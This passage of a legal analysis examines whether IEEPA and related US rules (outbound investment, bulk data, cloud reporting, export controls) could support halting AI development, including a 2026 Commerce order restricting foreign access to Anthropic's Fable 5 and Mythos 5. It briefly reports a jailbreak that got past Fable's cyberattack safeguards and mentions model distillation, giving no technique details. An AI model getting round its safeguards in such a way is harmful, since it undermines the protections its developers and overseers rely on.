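Part 850 shows that the government can write an IEEPA rule that depends on how much computation went into an AI system. The general threshold applies even if the system has no military purpose and has never harmed anyone. An order to halt AI development would need to separate large training runs from ordinary software, and the order's drafters could borrow the rule's definition.

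However, the foreign link that IEEPA requires comes from the Chinese company, and the FLOP threshold only helps the Treasury decide which Chinese companies matter. If the Delaware fund invested in a Seattle company with no Chinese owners, it would owe the Treasury no report under Part 850, even if that company had trained a model a thousand times larger than the one in Hangzhou.

The rule does not stop the Hangzhou company from training its model either, since the company can use money from Chinese banks or a fund in Abu Dhabi. Part 850 might slow the company down by making capital and expertise scarcer, but an AI halt would forbid the training itself.

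The rule comes closest to a domestic halt in its treatment of joint ventures. Suppose an American company and a Chinese company plan a joint laboratory in Texas to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The American company may not enter the venture, even though the chips, staff and electricity would all be in the United States. IEEPA would then have prevented a large training run on American soil. But Part 850 would not stop the American company from training the same model in the same building without its Chinese partner.

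## The bulk sensitive data rule

A hospital chain in Tennessee has no obligations under the Justice Department's bulk data rule if it only keeps its patients' genetic data on its own servers. If it pays a laboratory in Shanghai to analyse the genes of more than 100 of those patients, it will normally break the law. Whether the rule applies depends on who could get access to the data, even if the data never leave the United States.

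In Executive Order 14117, signed on 28 February 2024, President Biden told the attorney general to write the rule. The regulations, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect on 8 April 2025, and further duties such as audits began on 6 October 2025. The Department of Justice announced the final text in *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which cites journalists who bought phone location data from an American broker. They found signals from as many as 189 devices inside a German air base where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons.

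The rule closely fits the declared threat because it stops American companies from giving hostile governments the data that Biden found those governments were seeking. Even the trade court that struck down the tariffs aimed at drug trafficking would probably accept that link.

Order 14117 repeats IEEPA's condition that a foreigner must have an interest in the property, and the regulations include this condition in their definition of a "transaction". It is easy to meet because the Justice Department, like the Treasury, counts every contract as property, and a Chinese buyer has an interest in its own contract. The stricter condition is that a country of concern, or a "covered person" connected with one, must be able to access the data.

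### Who counts as a covered person

A country of concern is a foreign government that, in the attorney general's judgment, has seriously harmed American security and is likely to exploit the data. The Secretaries of State and Commerce must agree. The eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern* still listed the same six governments, including China, Russia and Venezuela, in July 2026.

The full text of the regulations, the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, treats four groups as covered persons automatically:

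- companies organised under the law of a country of concern, or with their main place of business there
- other foreign companies, if countries of concern or covered persons own at least half of them
- foreigners outside the United States who work for one of those governments or companies
- foreigners who live mainly in a country of concern.

Citizenship does not determine who is a covered person under the rule. A Chinese citizen in Boston is a U.S. person, and a Russian who lives in Germany and works for a German firm is not a covered person. An American company half-owned by a Venezuelan investor is not one either, because the ownership test applies only to foreign companies.

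The attorney general can also designate individuals and companies by name, including American ones. The usual ground would be that a country of concern controls them or that they act on its behalf, but knowingly causing a violation of the rule is enough. An administration could therefore try to designate an American AI developer that had once sold data to a Chinese broker. Other American companies could then no longer sell the developer bulk data. That might hurt it badly, but would not forbid it to train anything. However, a sale between two wholly American companies may involve no property in which a foreigner has an interest, and would then not be a "transaction" under the rule.

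### How much data is "bulk"

Most data comes under the rule only above a certain amount:

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data, such as DNA sequences and genetic test results | 100 Americans |
| Other human "'omic" data, from large-scale analysis of proteins, RNA or chemical changes that affect genes | 1,000 Americans |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 Americans |
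| Locations accurate to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 American devices |
| Health data | 10,000 Americans |
| Financial data | 10,000 Americans |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 Americans |

Some of these limits are much lower than the word "bulk" suggests, as Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) points out. A company must add up its dealings with the same foreign party over the previous 12 months, so it cannot stay below the limit by selling 2,000 patients' records at a time. If a data set combines several types of data, the lowest of their limits applies.

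The rule covers sensitive data even when it is anonymised or encrypted. It sets no minimum quantity for government-related data, which includes location data from listed sensitive sites and any sensitive data that the seller markets as being about government staff. The department gives the example of a data set advertised as covering "military personnel who like to read".

The rule does not cover data that is already public, such as data in an open online repository, so it exempts much of the text that AI developers collect from the web. But a developer can turn public material into covered data. In another of the department's examples, a company derives face scans from public social media photographs to train facial-recognition software. The company then holds bulk biometric data, so the rule applies if it hires someone who lives in a country of concern as project manager for the database.

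### What the rule bans and what it restricts

Americans may not engage in "data brokerage" with a covered person. The term covers selling data, licensing it or making a similar commercial deal, where the recipient did not collect the data directly from the people it describes. The ban applies even to companies that do not consider themselves data brokers. For example, an app maker breaks the rule if it gives a Chinese advertising exchange the internet addresses and advertising identifiers of more than 100,000 American devices when selling advertising space.

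The rule treats human 'omic data more strictly. Americans may not give a covered person access to it in bulk through any dealing the rule regulates, including employment. The same ban applies to blood, tissue and other samples from which someone could derive the data in bulk.

For other data, the rule allows three kinds of agreement with covered persons if the American company meets the government's security requirements:

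- a vendor agreement, such as paying a Chinese company to store an app's location data
- an employment agreement, which includes a seat on the board
- an investment agreement, such as selling a Chinese fund a majority of a data centre that will hold health records.

The rule exempts small passive investments, research under a federal grant, and many routine transfers in banking, telecommunications, payroll and drug approval. An American hospital with a federal grant may hire a Chinese laboratory to study patients' genes if the work is part of the funded research.

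The rule also does not cover every transfer that could give Chinese parties access to data, because the department chose to regulate commercial dealings. An American scientist and a Chinese one may exchange bulk genetic data while writing a paper together, as long as no money or other benefit changes hands. It would be unlawful for a Chinese university to pay for the research and get the data in return, though the intelligence risk could be the same.

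The Department of Justice reads IEEPA's exemption for "information or informational materials" as limited to expressive material, such as films and publications. On its reading, the exemption excludes anything "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive", as well as material that does not yet exist when the parties make the deal. Both exclusions would make it hard for an AI developer to claim the exemption, since model weights look technical and a chatbot writes its answers after the customer has subscribed. A court would not have to accept the department's reading, though. The statute does not mention expression, and its wording might seem to cover a sale of data.

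### What a company must do internally

An American company that makes one of the restricted agreements takes on these duties:

- **Access controls.** It must follow requirements set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026), in *Act before the notice arrives*, describe as safeguards for the organisation, its systems and the data itself, designed to keep covered persons from reaching the data.
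- **A compliance program.** It must log what data is involved, who the parties are, what they will do with the data and how it travels. A responsible employee must certify the written policies every year.
- **Audits.** An independent auditor must examine the program, the records and the security measures for each calendar year in which the company has a restricted agreement.
- **Records.** The company must keep them for at least 10 years.
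- **Reports.** A company that has a restricted agreement involving cloud computing must report every year if countries of concern or covered persons own 25% or more of it.

A company cannot substitute its own security measures, even if it believes they work just as well. It also cannot avoid the audits by encrypting the data, because the department disregards the effect of the required security measures when it decides whether a covered person has access. A Chinese vendor that can open only encrypted files therefore still has "access" to them, and the American company must still keep records and be audited.

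The company must block the access and still comply as if the access existed, so that the department can check its encryption. Without that check, a company could declare its own encryption adequate, and nobody would find out that it wasn't until the data was gone.

### Resale through a friendly country

A Chinese company that cannot buy data from an American broker might buy it from a Belgian one instead. To prevent this, the rule requires an American who sells bulk data to any foreigner to include a contract term forbidding resale to countries of concern and covered persons. The sale is unlawful without that term. If the seller learns or suspects that the buyer has broken it, the seller has 14 days to tell the Justice Department.

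The department's compliance guide offers sample contract wording, which Corporate Compliance Insights' *What DOJ Expects From Bulk Data Transfer Compliance Program* reproduces. The wording gives the buyer a revocable licence and forbids the buyer to resell, sub-license or lease the data to countries of concern or covered persons. The United States thus restricts a Belgian company's later sales through a private contract, without claiming to regulate the company directly.

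This duty applies only to data brokerage. Suppose an American genetics company stores its database with the same Belgian firm, and the firm hires engineers in China to maintain it. The rule normally covers neither the storage contract, because the Belgian firm is not a covered person, nor the engineers' contracts, because they are between foreigners. The American company would be liable if it had set up the arrangement to evade the rule. This is still a sizeable gap, because the engineers in China could see the genetic data even if no one intended evasion.

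### An AI developer with an engineer in China

Suppose a developer in Denver buys the health records of 50,000 Americans from an American hospital group and trains a medical model on them. One of its engineers is a Chinese citizen who lives in Shanghai. The developer sells subscriptions to the model worldwide.

| What the developer does | Under the rule |
|---|---|
| Buys the records and trains the model in Denver | Free |
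| Gives the Shanghai engineer access to the records | Restricted |
| Gives her access when they include genomic data on more than 100 patients | Banned |
| Employs her on work that has nothing to do with the records | Free |
| Sells a Chinese company access to a model that can reproduce the records | Banned |
| Sells a French clinic access to the same model | Allowed with a resale clause |
| Sells a Chinese company access to a model that cannot reproduce the records | Free |

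The rule does not restrict the training because no covered person gets access to anything. The engineer's case resembles one of the department's examples, in which a financial company hires a data scientist in a country of concern to develop an AI assistant. The data scientist's administrator rights let him download customers' financial data in bulk, so his employment is restricted. The Denver developer could avoid the restriction by moving its engineer to Colorado, where she would become a U.S. person, or by giving her different work. If only a password separates her from the records, it is less clear whether her employment is restricted, because the department disregards required security measures when it decides who has access.

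The rule can prohibit selling access to an AI model that can reveal the sensitive data it was trained on. In an example from the Department of Justice, an American subsidiary of a company in a country of concern trains a chatbot in the United States on Americans' health data, and the chatbot can reproduce that data in response to certain prompts. The department explains that licensing a chatbot does not necessarily give the customer access to its training data, but that here the subsidiary knew or should have known that it would. Selling subscriptions to covered persons, including the subsidiary's parent, is therefore prohibited data brokerage.

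The department's reasoning does not depend on the Chinese parent, so it should apply to the Denver developer too. Since "should have known" is enough, the developer needs to test whether its model repeats patients' records before selling access in China. The regulations do not specify how thorough the tests must be, or how many records a model must be able to reveal for the rule to apply. Presumably a model that had memorised three patients' files would fall well short of the 10,000 needed for health data.

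The French clinic's row follows from the same reasoning. If access to a model that leaks its training data counts as access to that data, selling the model to the clinic is data brokerage with a foreign buyer, and the contract needs the resale clause. The Shanghai engineer might likewise have access to the records merely because she can use the model. The department's examples cover neither situation, and the department says they illustrate the regulations without changing them.

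### Guidance, enforcement and private lawsuits

In April 2025, the Justice Department published a compliance guide for the rule and more than 100 answers to common questions. It described the rules as "effectively export controls" in its press release, *Justice Department Implements Critical National Security Program to Protect Americans' Sensitive Data* (2025). According to TechTarget, the department said it would not prioritize civil enforcement before 8 July 2025.

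The Department of Justice also warned that its published answers create no enforceable rights. A company that wants more certainty can describe an actual deal and ask for a signed advisory opinion, which it may rely on until the department revokes it.

By August 2026, inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount in IEEPA's civil penalty to $377,700. Anderson and colleagues, lawyers at White & Case, call enforcement "active" but do not name any case that the department has brought, and the cases they describe are private lawsuits.

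Private individuals cannot sue under the rule, so the plaintiffs rely on a federal law against intercepting communications. Under that law, an interception is usually lawful if one party to the communication consented, and a website can consent to an advertising company tracking its visitors. But consent is no defence if the purpose of the interception was to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending the visitors' data to companies linked to countries of concern breaks the bulk data rule, and that this violation counts as such a crime or civil wrong.

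On 16 June 2026 a federal court in Illinois let one of these suits, *Baker v. Index Exchange*, proceed. A similar suit against Xandr was awaiting a ruling in August, and a court in California had combined another with wider litigation against Google. The Illinois ruling lets the plaintiffs gather evidence but does not establish that Index Exchange broke the rule. Still, these suits could produce the first court decisions on what the rule means. A defendant might also argue that IEEPA does not authorise the rule, although a company accused of sending Americans' data to China would not be the best one to make that argument.

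### Congress's data-broker statute

In April 2024, two months after Biden signed Order 14117, Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFAA). It bars data brokers from selling or otherwise providing Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries and the companies they control. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces it.

The Department of Justice considered PADFAA inadequate. It wrote that no federal law at the time categorically prevented Americans from giving hostile countries access to such data through brokerage, vendor, employment or investment agreements. PADFAA covers data brokers, so it would not stop a hospital from hiring a Chinese company to run its computers. The department also found gaps in Order 13873, which does not broadly restrict the sale of data.

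PADFAA is weaker evidence than the COINS Act that Congress endorsed a president's use of IEEPA, because Congress wrote a separate, narrower law and left the order unchanged. A government lawyer could argue that Congress knew about the order and did nothing to stop it, while an opponent could reply that Congress considered the same problem and chose to regulate only brokers. Neither inference is strong, because Congress passed PADFAA before the department had proposed its detailed rule.

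The statute shows that Congress can restrict these sales without an emergency. If a president let the 2019 emergency lapse, the bulk data rule would lose its legal basis, but the statutory ban on brokers' sales would remain.

### Ending the foreign access

Of the three rules, this one goes furthest into a company's internal affairs. Commerce told Kaspersky what it could not sell, and the Treasury tells a fund which shares it may not buy. The Justice Department tells a company which security measures to install, what its staff must certify and what an outside auditor must check each year. These requirements can apply even if the data stays in an American data centre. A president who wanted to supervise AI developers closely could copy much of this rule and point out that its requirements are already imposed under IEEPA.

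But a company that ends its last restricted agreement no longer has to arrange audits for later years. It must still keep its old records, and if it rejects an offer to buy data that the rule bars it from selling, it must report the rejection within 14 days. The department can also demand information under oath. Otherwise, this rule does not restrict how the company holds or uses the same data.

In the department's chatbot example, a Chinese-owned company trains an AI system on Americans' medical data. The department identified a violation only when the company licensed the system to covered persons, and did not suggest that the training was unlawful. It had some room to go further, because Order 14117 covers the "use" and "holding" of property.

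Another example helps an AI developer even more. An American app company gives its users' data to an American advertising exchange, which sells it to advertisers in a country of concern. The exchange breaks the rule, but the app company does not, because its own deal "would not be a transaction because it is between U.S. persons". A developer could quote this as the Justice Department's view that a purely American dealing is outside the power the rule implements.

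The quotation would not settle the matter, because a foreigner may own part of the property that two Americans exchange. The department also applies its own statement inconsistently, since it treats contracts with an American company as restricted if it has designated that company a covered person. And the regulations expressly leave the government's other IEEPA powers unchanged.

A more practical objection is that cutting foreign links can be very expensive, so a developer with customers and engineers in many countries might accept intrusive conditions to keep those links. A president could try to use this by allowing foreign dealings, including sales to users of particular nationalities, only for developers that met the government's safety standards. The conditions would still have to address the declared foreign threat. CISA's requirements do so by keeping foreigners away from the data,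 but a limit on the size of a domestic training run would need a different justification. A developer willing to lose its foreign business could also refuse the conditions and continue training.

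## Foreign users as the trigger, from cloud reporting to the 2026 order to Anthropic

The bulk data rule restricts the sale of an AI model only if the model can reveal Americans' data to certain foreigners. Two other measures came closer to AI development. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models on their machines. In June 2026 the department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched the models off for Americans as well.

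### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

A cloud company rents out the computers in its data centres, so a customer in Seoul can train a model on chips in Virginia without importing anything. Foreign hackers rent these computers too, because traffic from Virginia looks less suspicious to American targets than traffic from abroad. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order relies on IEEPA and on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015.

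Order 13984 also lets Commerce act against particular customers. If a foreigner has a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, Commerce may forbid cloud companies to keep an account for that person. It may also forbid accounts for a whole country with a significant number of such users. Closing a foreign laboratory's account would end any training run it had under way on American servers. But Commerce would be acting because of the customer's record of attacks, and the cloud company could still rent the same chips to an American.

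President Biden added AI training in Order 14110, his long order of October 2023 on AI safety. Commerce combined the two instructions in a proposed rule that it published on 29 January 2024. A cloud company would have had to report a deal that met three conditions:

- The customer was a foreign person, or was acting for one.
- The deal resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model.
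- The model had capabilities that could help with cyberattacks, such as finding weak points in software.

The company would have had to report a deal within 15 days of the deal taking place or of learning about it. The proposal made no exception for friendly countries, so the company would have had to report a British start-up's training run just as it would a Chinese one's. The customer's contract for the computers would have met IEEPA's property condition.

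Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 but issued no final rule before Biden left office. Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to write the AI part of the rule. The identity checks still have a basis in Order 13984, but no final rule seems to have followed, so cloud companies are not required to run the checks or file the reports.

### One order, two statutes

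Order 14110 also required reports from American developers. Biden based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, the law to which Congress later added its outbound investment rules.

| | A foreign customer's training run | An American developer's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | IEEPA | Defense Production Act |
| Who reports | The cloud company | The developer |
| What they report | Who the customer is and that the run exists | Training plans, protection of the weights and results of safety tests |
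| Initial threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |

Suppose a company from São Paulo and a company from Portland, Oregon, rented the same data centre in Virginia to train identical models with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The cloud company would have reported the São Paulo company's run under IEEPA, and the Portland company would have reported its own run under the Defense Production Act.

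The difference suggests that Biden's lawyers read IEEPA narrowly. The Portland company might well have had a German shareholder and thousands of foreign users, and under the broad reading, either would have been enough for the statute to apply. The lawyers could then have used IEEPA for both companies, but they used it only where the foreigner was doing the training.

The drafters may have had other reasons for choosing the Defense Production Act, though. It already lets the government collect information from American industry for national defence without declaring an emergency, so a cautious lawyer would choose it even if he thought IEEPA would also work. The emergency that supported the cloud proposal concerned foreign cyberattacks, and reports about the Portland company would have done little to deal with those. So the drafters may have doubted that they could meet IEEPA's requirement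 of a foreign threat, rather than its requirement of a foreign interest in property. They were also only asking for information, so they never had to decide whether IEEPA would let them stop either run.

### Three days after the release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks some of Fable's extra safeguards and went only to a limited group of organisations.

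On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about both models. It required a licence before any export "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found it. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, the White House's former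 AI adviser, described the jailbreak as far more serious and compared the result to a working cyber weapon.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. On 26 June, Lutnick let it provide Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

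### Why lawyers look to export law

Lawyers suspected from the beginning that Lutnick was not using IEEPA. Before the order's text was public, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) as the most likely authority, because it is the Commerce Department's main statute for dual-use exports (civilian technology with military uses).

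The letter turned out to cite ECRA. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an export-control expert who said that Commerce had never used the interim-control power before.

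The difference between the statutes matters for an AI halt because ECRA requires neither a declared emergency nor a foreign interest in property. Commerce therefore did not have to find a foreign shareholder or trace the ownership of Anthropic's chips. It did need an export, which the statute defines to include releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". For example, if an American engineer shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague in Texas, the law treats the designs as having gone to India.

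Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that IEEPA would have been a worse basis for the order to Anthropic. One reason it gives is that Order 13873 was meant for technology coming into the country. That is right, since nobody claimed that a foreign adversary had supplied Fable. The other reason is IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. This is less certain, because the Justice Department thinks the exemption covers only expressive material.

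IEEPA might have suited the government better in one respect, because the president could forbid Anthropic to perform its contracts with foreign subscribers without showing that anything had been exported. The emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which supports the cloud order, was already in place and fits the fear of a jailbreak fairly well. But using IEEPA would have taken a new order or regulation, and Commerce could already act faster under ECRA.

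### A private letter

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Some export regulations require a licence only after Commerce has told a company that a particular transaction is too risky. Commerce can do this by private letter, without publishing a draft or taking comments, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security notes that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, often before announcing wider restrictions on China.

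The recipient may apply for a licence but may not make the export until Commerce grants one. Kaspersky, by contrast, had a chance to reply before its ban. Anthropic got its letter three days after releasing Fable, although officials had already asked it to hold the models back, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and public notice that ECRA requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had been necessary. His reason, according to S&P Global (2026), was that "is informed" letters do not need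 the sign-offs that licence applications do. That may be a good answer for the military intelligence regulation, but it does not obviously answer the members' question about emerging technologies.

### Is using a model an export?

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on a server and only an answer crosses the border. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 provide that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review draws a comparison with ordinary software, where giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run is not treated as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

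The government's best reply concerns "distillation", in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If users can copy much of a model's ability by querying it, access starts to look like a transfer of the technology. But that would justify limits on mass querying more easily than a ban that also covers ordinary foreign users, such as a Canadian accountant who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

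Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on particular outputs and on all use. Weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also fit, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. He considers a ban on all foreign use much harder to defend. The government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

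In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because Congress sometimes legislates to settle doubt about whether a power already exists.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claims the order went beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, allow. Lutnick's letter did not rely on IEEPA, so Legion presumably wanted to stop the government from invoking it later. The Administrative Procedure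 Act claim faces an obstacle, because ECRA exempts decisions made under it from most of that Act, including its provisions on judicial review.

### The years when IEEPA carried the export rules

For 17 years before ECRA, the export rules depended on IEEPA. The previous statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, was temporary and expired in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared an emergency over foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology, and ordered that the existing regulations continue under IEEPA. He and his successors renewed the emergency every year. In August 2018, Congress passed ECRA, which gave the regulations a permanent basis and kept the existing ones in force.

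Those regulations included the rule on deemed exports, so from 2001 to 2018 the government used IEEPA to decide which foreign engineers could see controlled designs inside American laboratories. This is a useful precedent for applying IEEPA to an AI company's foreign staff. It is much less useful for American staff, because the rule required a licence only when the recipient was foreign.

The episode also shows how readily presidents used emergency powers to replace a statute that Congress had let lapse. Bush could point to a long practice of earlier presidents doing the same. Nobody could make that argument for an AI halt, because Congress has never passed a licensing law for AI training that an emergency order could keep in force.

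### How a limit on foreigners stopped Americans

The June letter did not forbid Americans to use either model, so Anthropic could legally have kept selling them access. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies also build such models into their own software, so a request to Fable might come from an automated program with people of several nationalities behind it. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

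Reed Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, writes that Anthropic "chose" to withdraw the models completely. This is true in the narrow sense that the letter did not restrict Americans' access, but Anthropic had few alternatives because it had to comply at once under threat of prosecution. It might have restored the models for Americans within weeks by checking passports. According to LBC, former White House official Dean Ball predicted that users would have to prove their citizenship.

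The identity checks in the cloud proposal would not have solved the problem. A French student in Boston is a U.S. person under Order 13984 because she is in the United States, but she is a foreign person under the export rules unless she is a U.S. citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. A cloud company could therefore have complied fully with the proposal without knowing which of its users were foreign persons under the export rules.

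It is unclear whether the government wanted Americans to lose access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government probably focused on foreigners only because export control was the one legal tool immediately available. The earlier request to hold the models back supports this, since it was not limited to foreign customers. But Albergotti reports that officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, so foreign access was at least part of the concern.

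By late June the order was working much like a licensing system for Americans. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which removed the licence requirement for listed organisations and their foreign employees. Although the American employees of those organisations had never legally needed a licence, the listed organisations got Mythos back and other American customers did not.

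*Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's agreement with the government included new safeguards, which block some cybersecurity questions and send them to an older, weaker model. The safeguards apply to American users too, although Commerce had claimed authority only over foreigners' access.

### The order that disclaimed licensing

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. As the National Law Review (2026) explains, the order forbids anyone to read its provisions as authorising mandatory licences for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. The article calls the order an "explicit prohibition" on mandatory licensing, which seems too strong because the order does not take away powers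 that Commerce has under other laws. Lutnick's letter therefore did not violate the order.

The disclaimer would still make it slightly harder for officials to claim later that an existing emergency order already lets them license AI development, because a developer could answer that the president expressly avoided creating such a system in June 2026. But the disclaimer does not bind the next president or stop the same president from changing his mind.

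Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if companies do not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI had already agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 initially only to a small group of approved partners. A developer that depends on foreign customers may therefore treat the voluntary process as compulsory, even if a court would not uphold a direct order to join it.

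### Training and internal use

The letter did not restrict training. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the acts that required a licence:

- sending or taking the models out of the United States
- sending them from one foreign country to another
- transferring them within a foreign country
- releasing them to a foreign person in the United States.

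The third item is an "in-country" transfer, which the regulations define as one inside a foreign country, though Axios described it as "domestic transfer". An American who shared Fable with another American in Chicago would not have needed a licence.

The order restricted internal use for only some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic confirmed in a statement that the order covered its foreign employees, but declined to say whether particular researchers born abroad had lost access. The letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos but did not mention Fable.

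Excluding foreign staff could still slow development. Rozenshtein warns that a control on the weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the weaknesses that worried the government. Such a control would also have a better legal basis than the ban on customers, because an employee who can access the weights gets the technology itself, not just the model's answers.

Anthropic could have put Americans and permanent residents in those jobs. Those employees could have run Fable inside the company the same evening, or started training its successor, without asking Commerce for a licence.

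## What the courts have allowed and refused

On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. President Trump had used the statute to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs and, citing an emergency over trade deficits, a tariff of at least 10% on goods from almost every other trading partner. Although the case did not involve AI, the justices had to interpret the clause that an order to halt AI development would rely on, and they disagreed about how skeptical judges should be when a president claims a large new power under it.

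### Why "regulate" did not include a tax

The government argued that the clause lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and that a tariff is one way to regulate imports. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the words "regulate" and "importation", which are separated by 16 others in the statute, "cannot bear such weight".

The Court read "regulate" to mean control by rules. Many federal statutes let an agency regulate something, but the government could not name one in which that power includes taxation. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate trading in shares but may not tax the trades. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. When Congress delegates its tariff power, it normally uses a word such as "duty"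 and limits the rate or the duration. No president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in almost half a century.

The government replied that because IEEPA lets a president prohibit imports altogether, it also lets him take the milder step of charging for them. The Court answered that a tariff differs from the listed powers "in kind, not degree", because it raises money for the Treasury.

This limits the ruling's usefulness to an AI developer. An order to stop a training run raises no money, and "prohibit" is one of the verbs in the clause. A president who tried to slow AI development by charging a fee for each large run might have more trouble than one who banned the runs, because the fee would look like a tax.

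### Domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce

To show that "regulate" does not cover taxation, Roberts compared it with the eight verbs around it. He wrote for the majority that each of the nine is a means of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce".

Six justices accepted that IEEPA reaches American companies, in a sentence that does not expressly limit the president's control to a company's foreign dealings. A government lawyer could argue that a few subscribers in Germany are enough to bring everything a developer does under that control.

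The examples Roberts gave after that sentence support the opposite reading, because they all concern business with foreigners. He mentioned blocking imports and prohibiting transactions, and cited orders against diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and against dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. It would be odd to say that a company working on its own computers is "engaged in foreign commerce" merely because another department sells subscriptions abroad.

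Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate opinion that Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, came closer to the narrow reading. She multiplied the clause's nine verbs by its eleven acts and got 99 things a president may do. One of them is to prohibit the use of property, which is what a training halt would do. But she described the 98 powers other than regulating imports as ways to impose "penalties, restrictions, or controls on foreign commerce". That description applies to what the president controls, not only to the company.

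How far the power extends remains unsettled. The Court declined to define the "metes and bounds" of the president's authority to regulate imports, and it had no reason to consider the limits of his authority to prohibit use. Lower courts will probably take the sentence about domestic actors seriously, but a judge could decide a case about AI either way without contradicting that sentence.

The justices also disagreed about how much weight the 1977 committee reports should carry. Jackson, writing alone, said such reports are among the best evidence of what Congress wanted. She would presumably give weight to the House committee's statement that the bill left out purely domestic transactions. Kagan cited the reports in a footnote as further support. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, rejected them as a guide to the statute's meaning, and the majority was not persuaded by inferences from "scant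 legislative history". A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on the House committee's statement without finding the same limit in the statute.

### How the justices split on major questions

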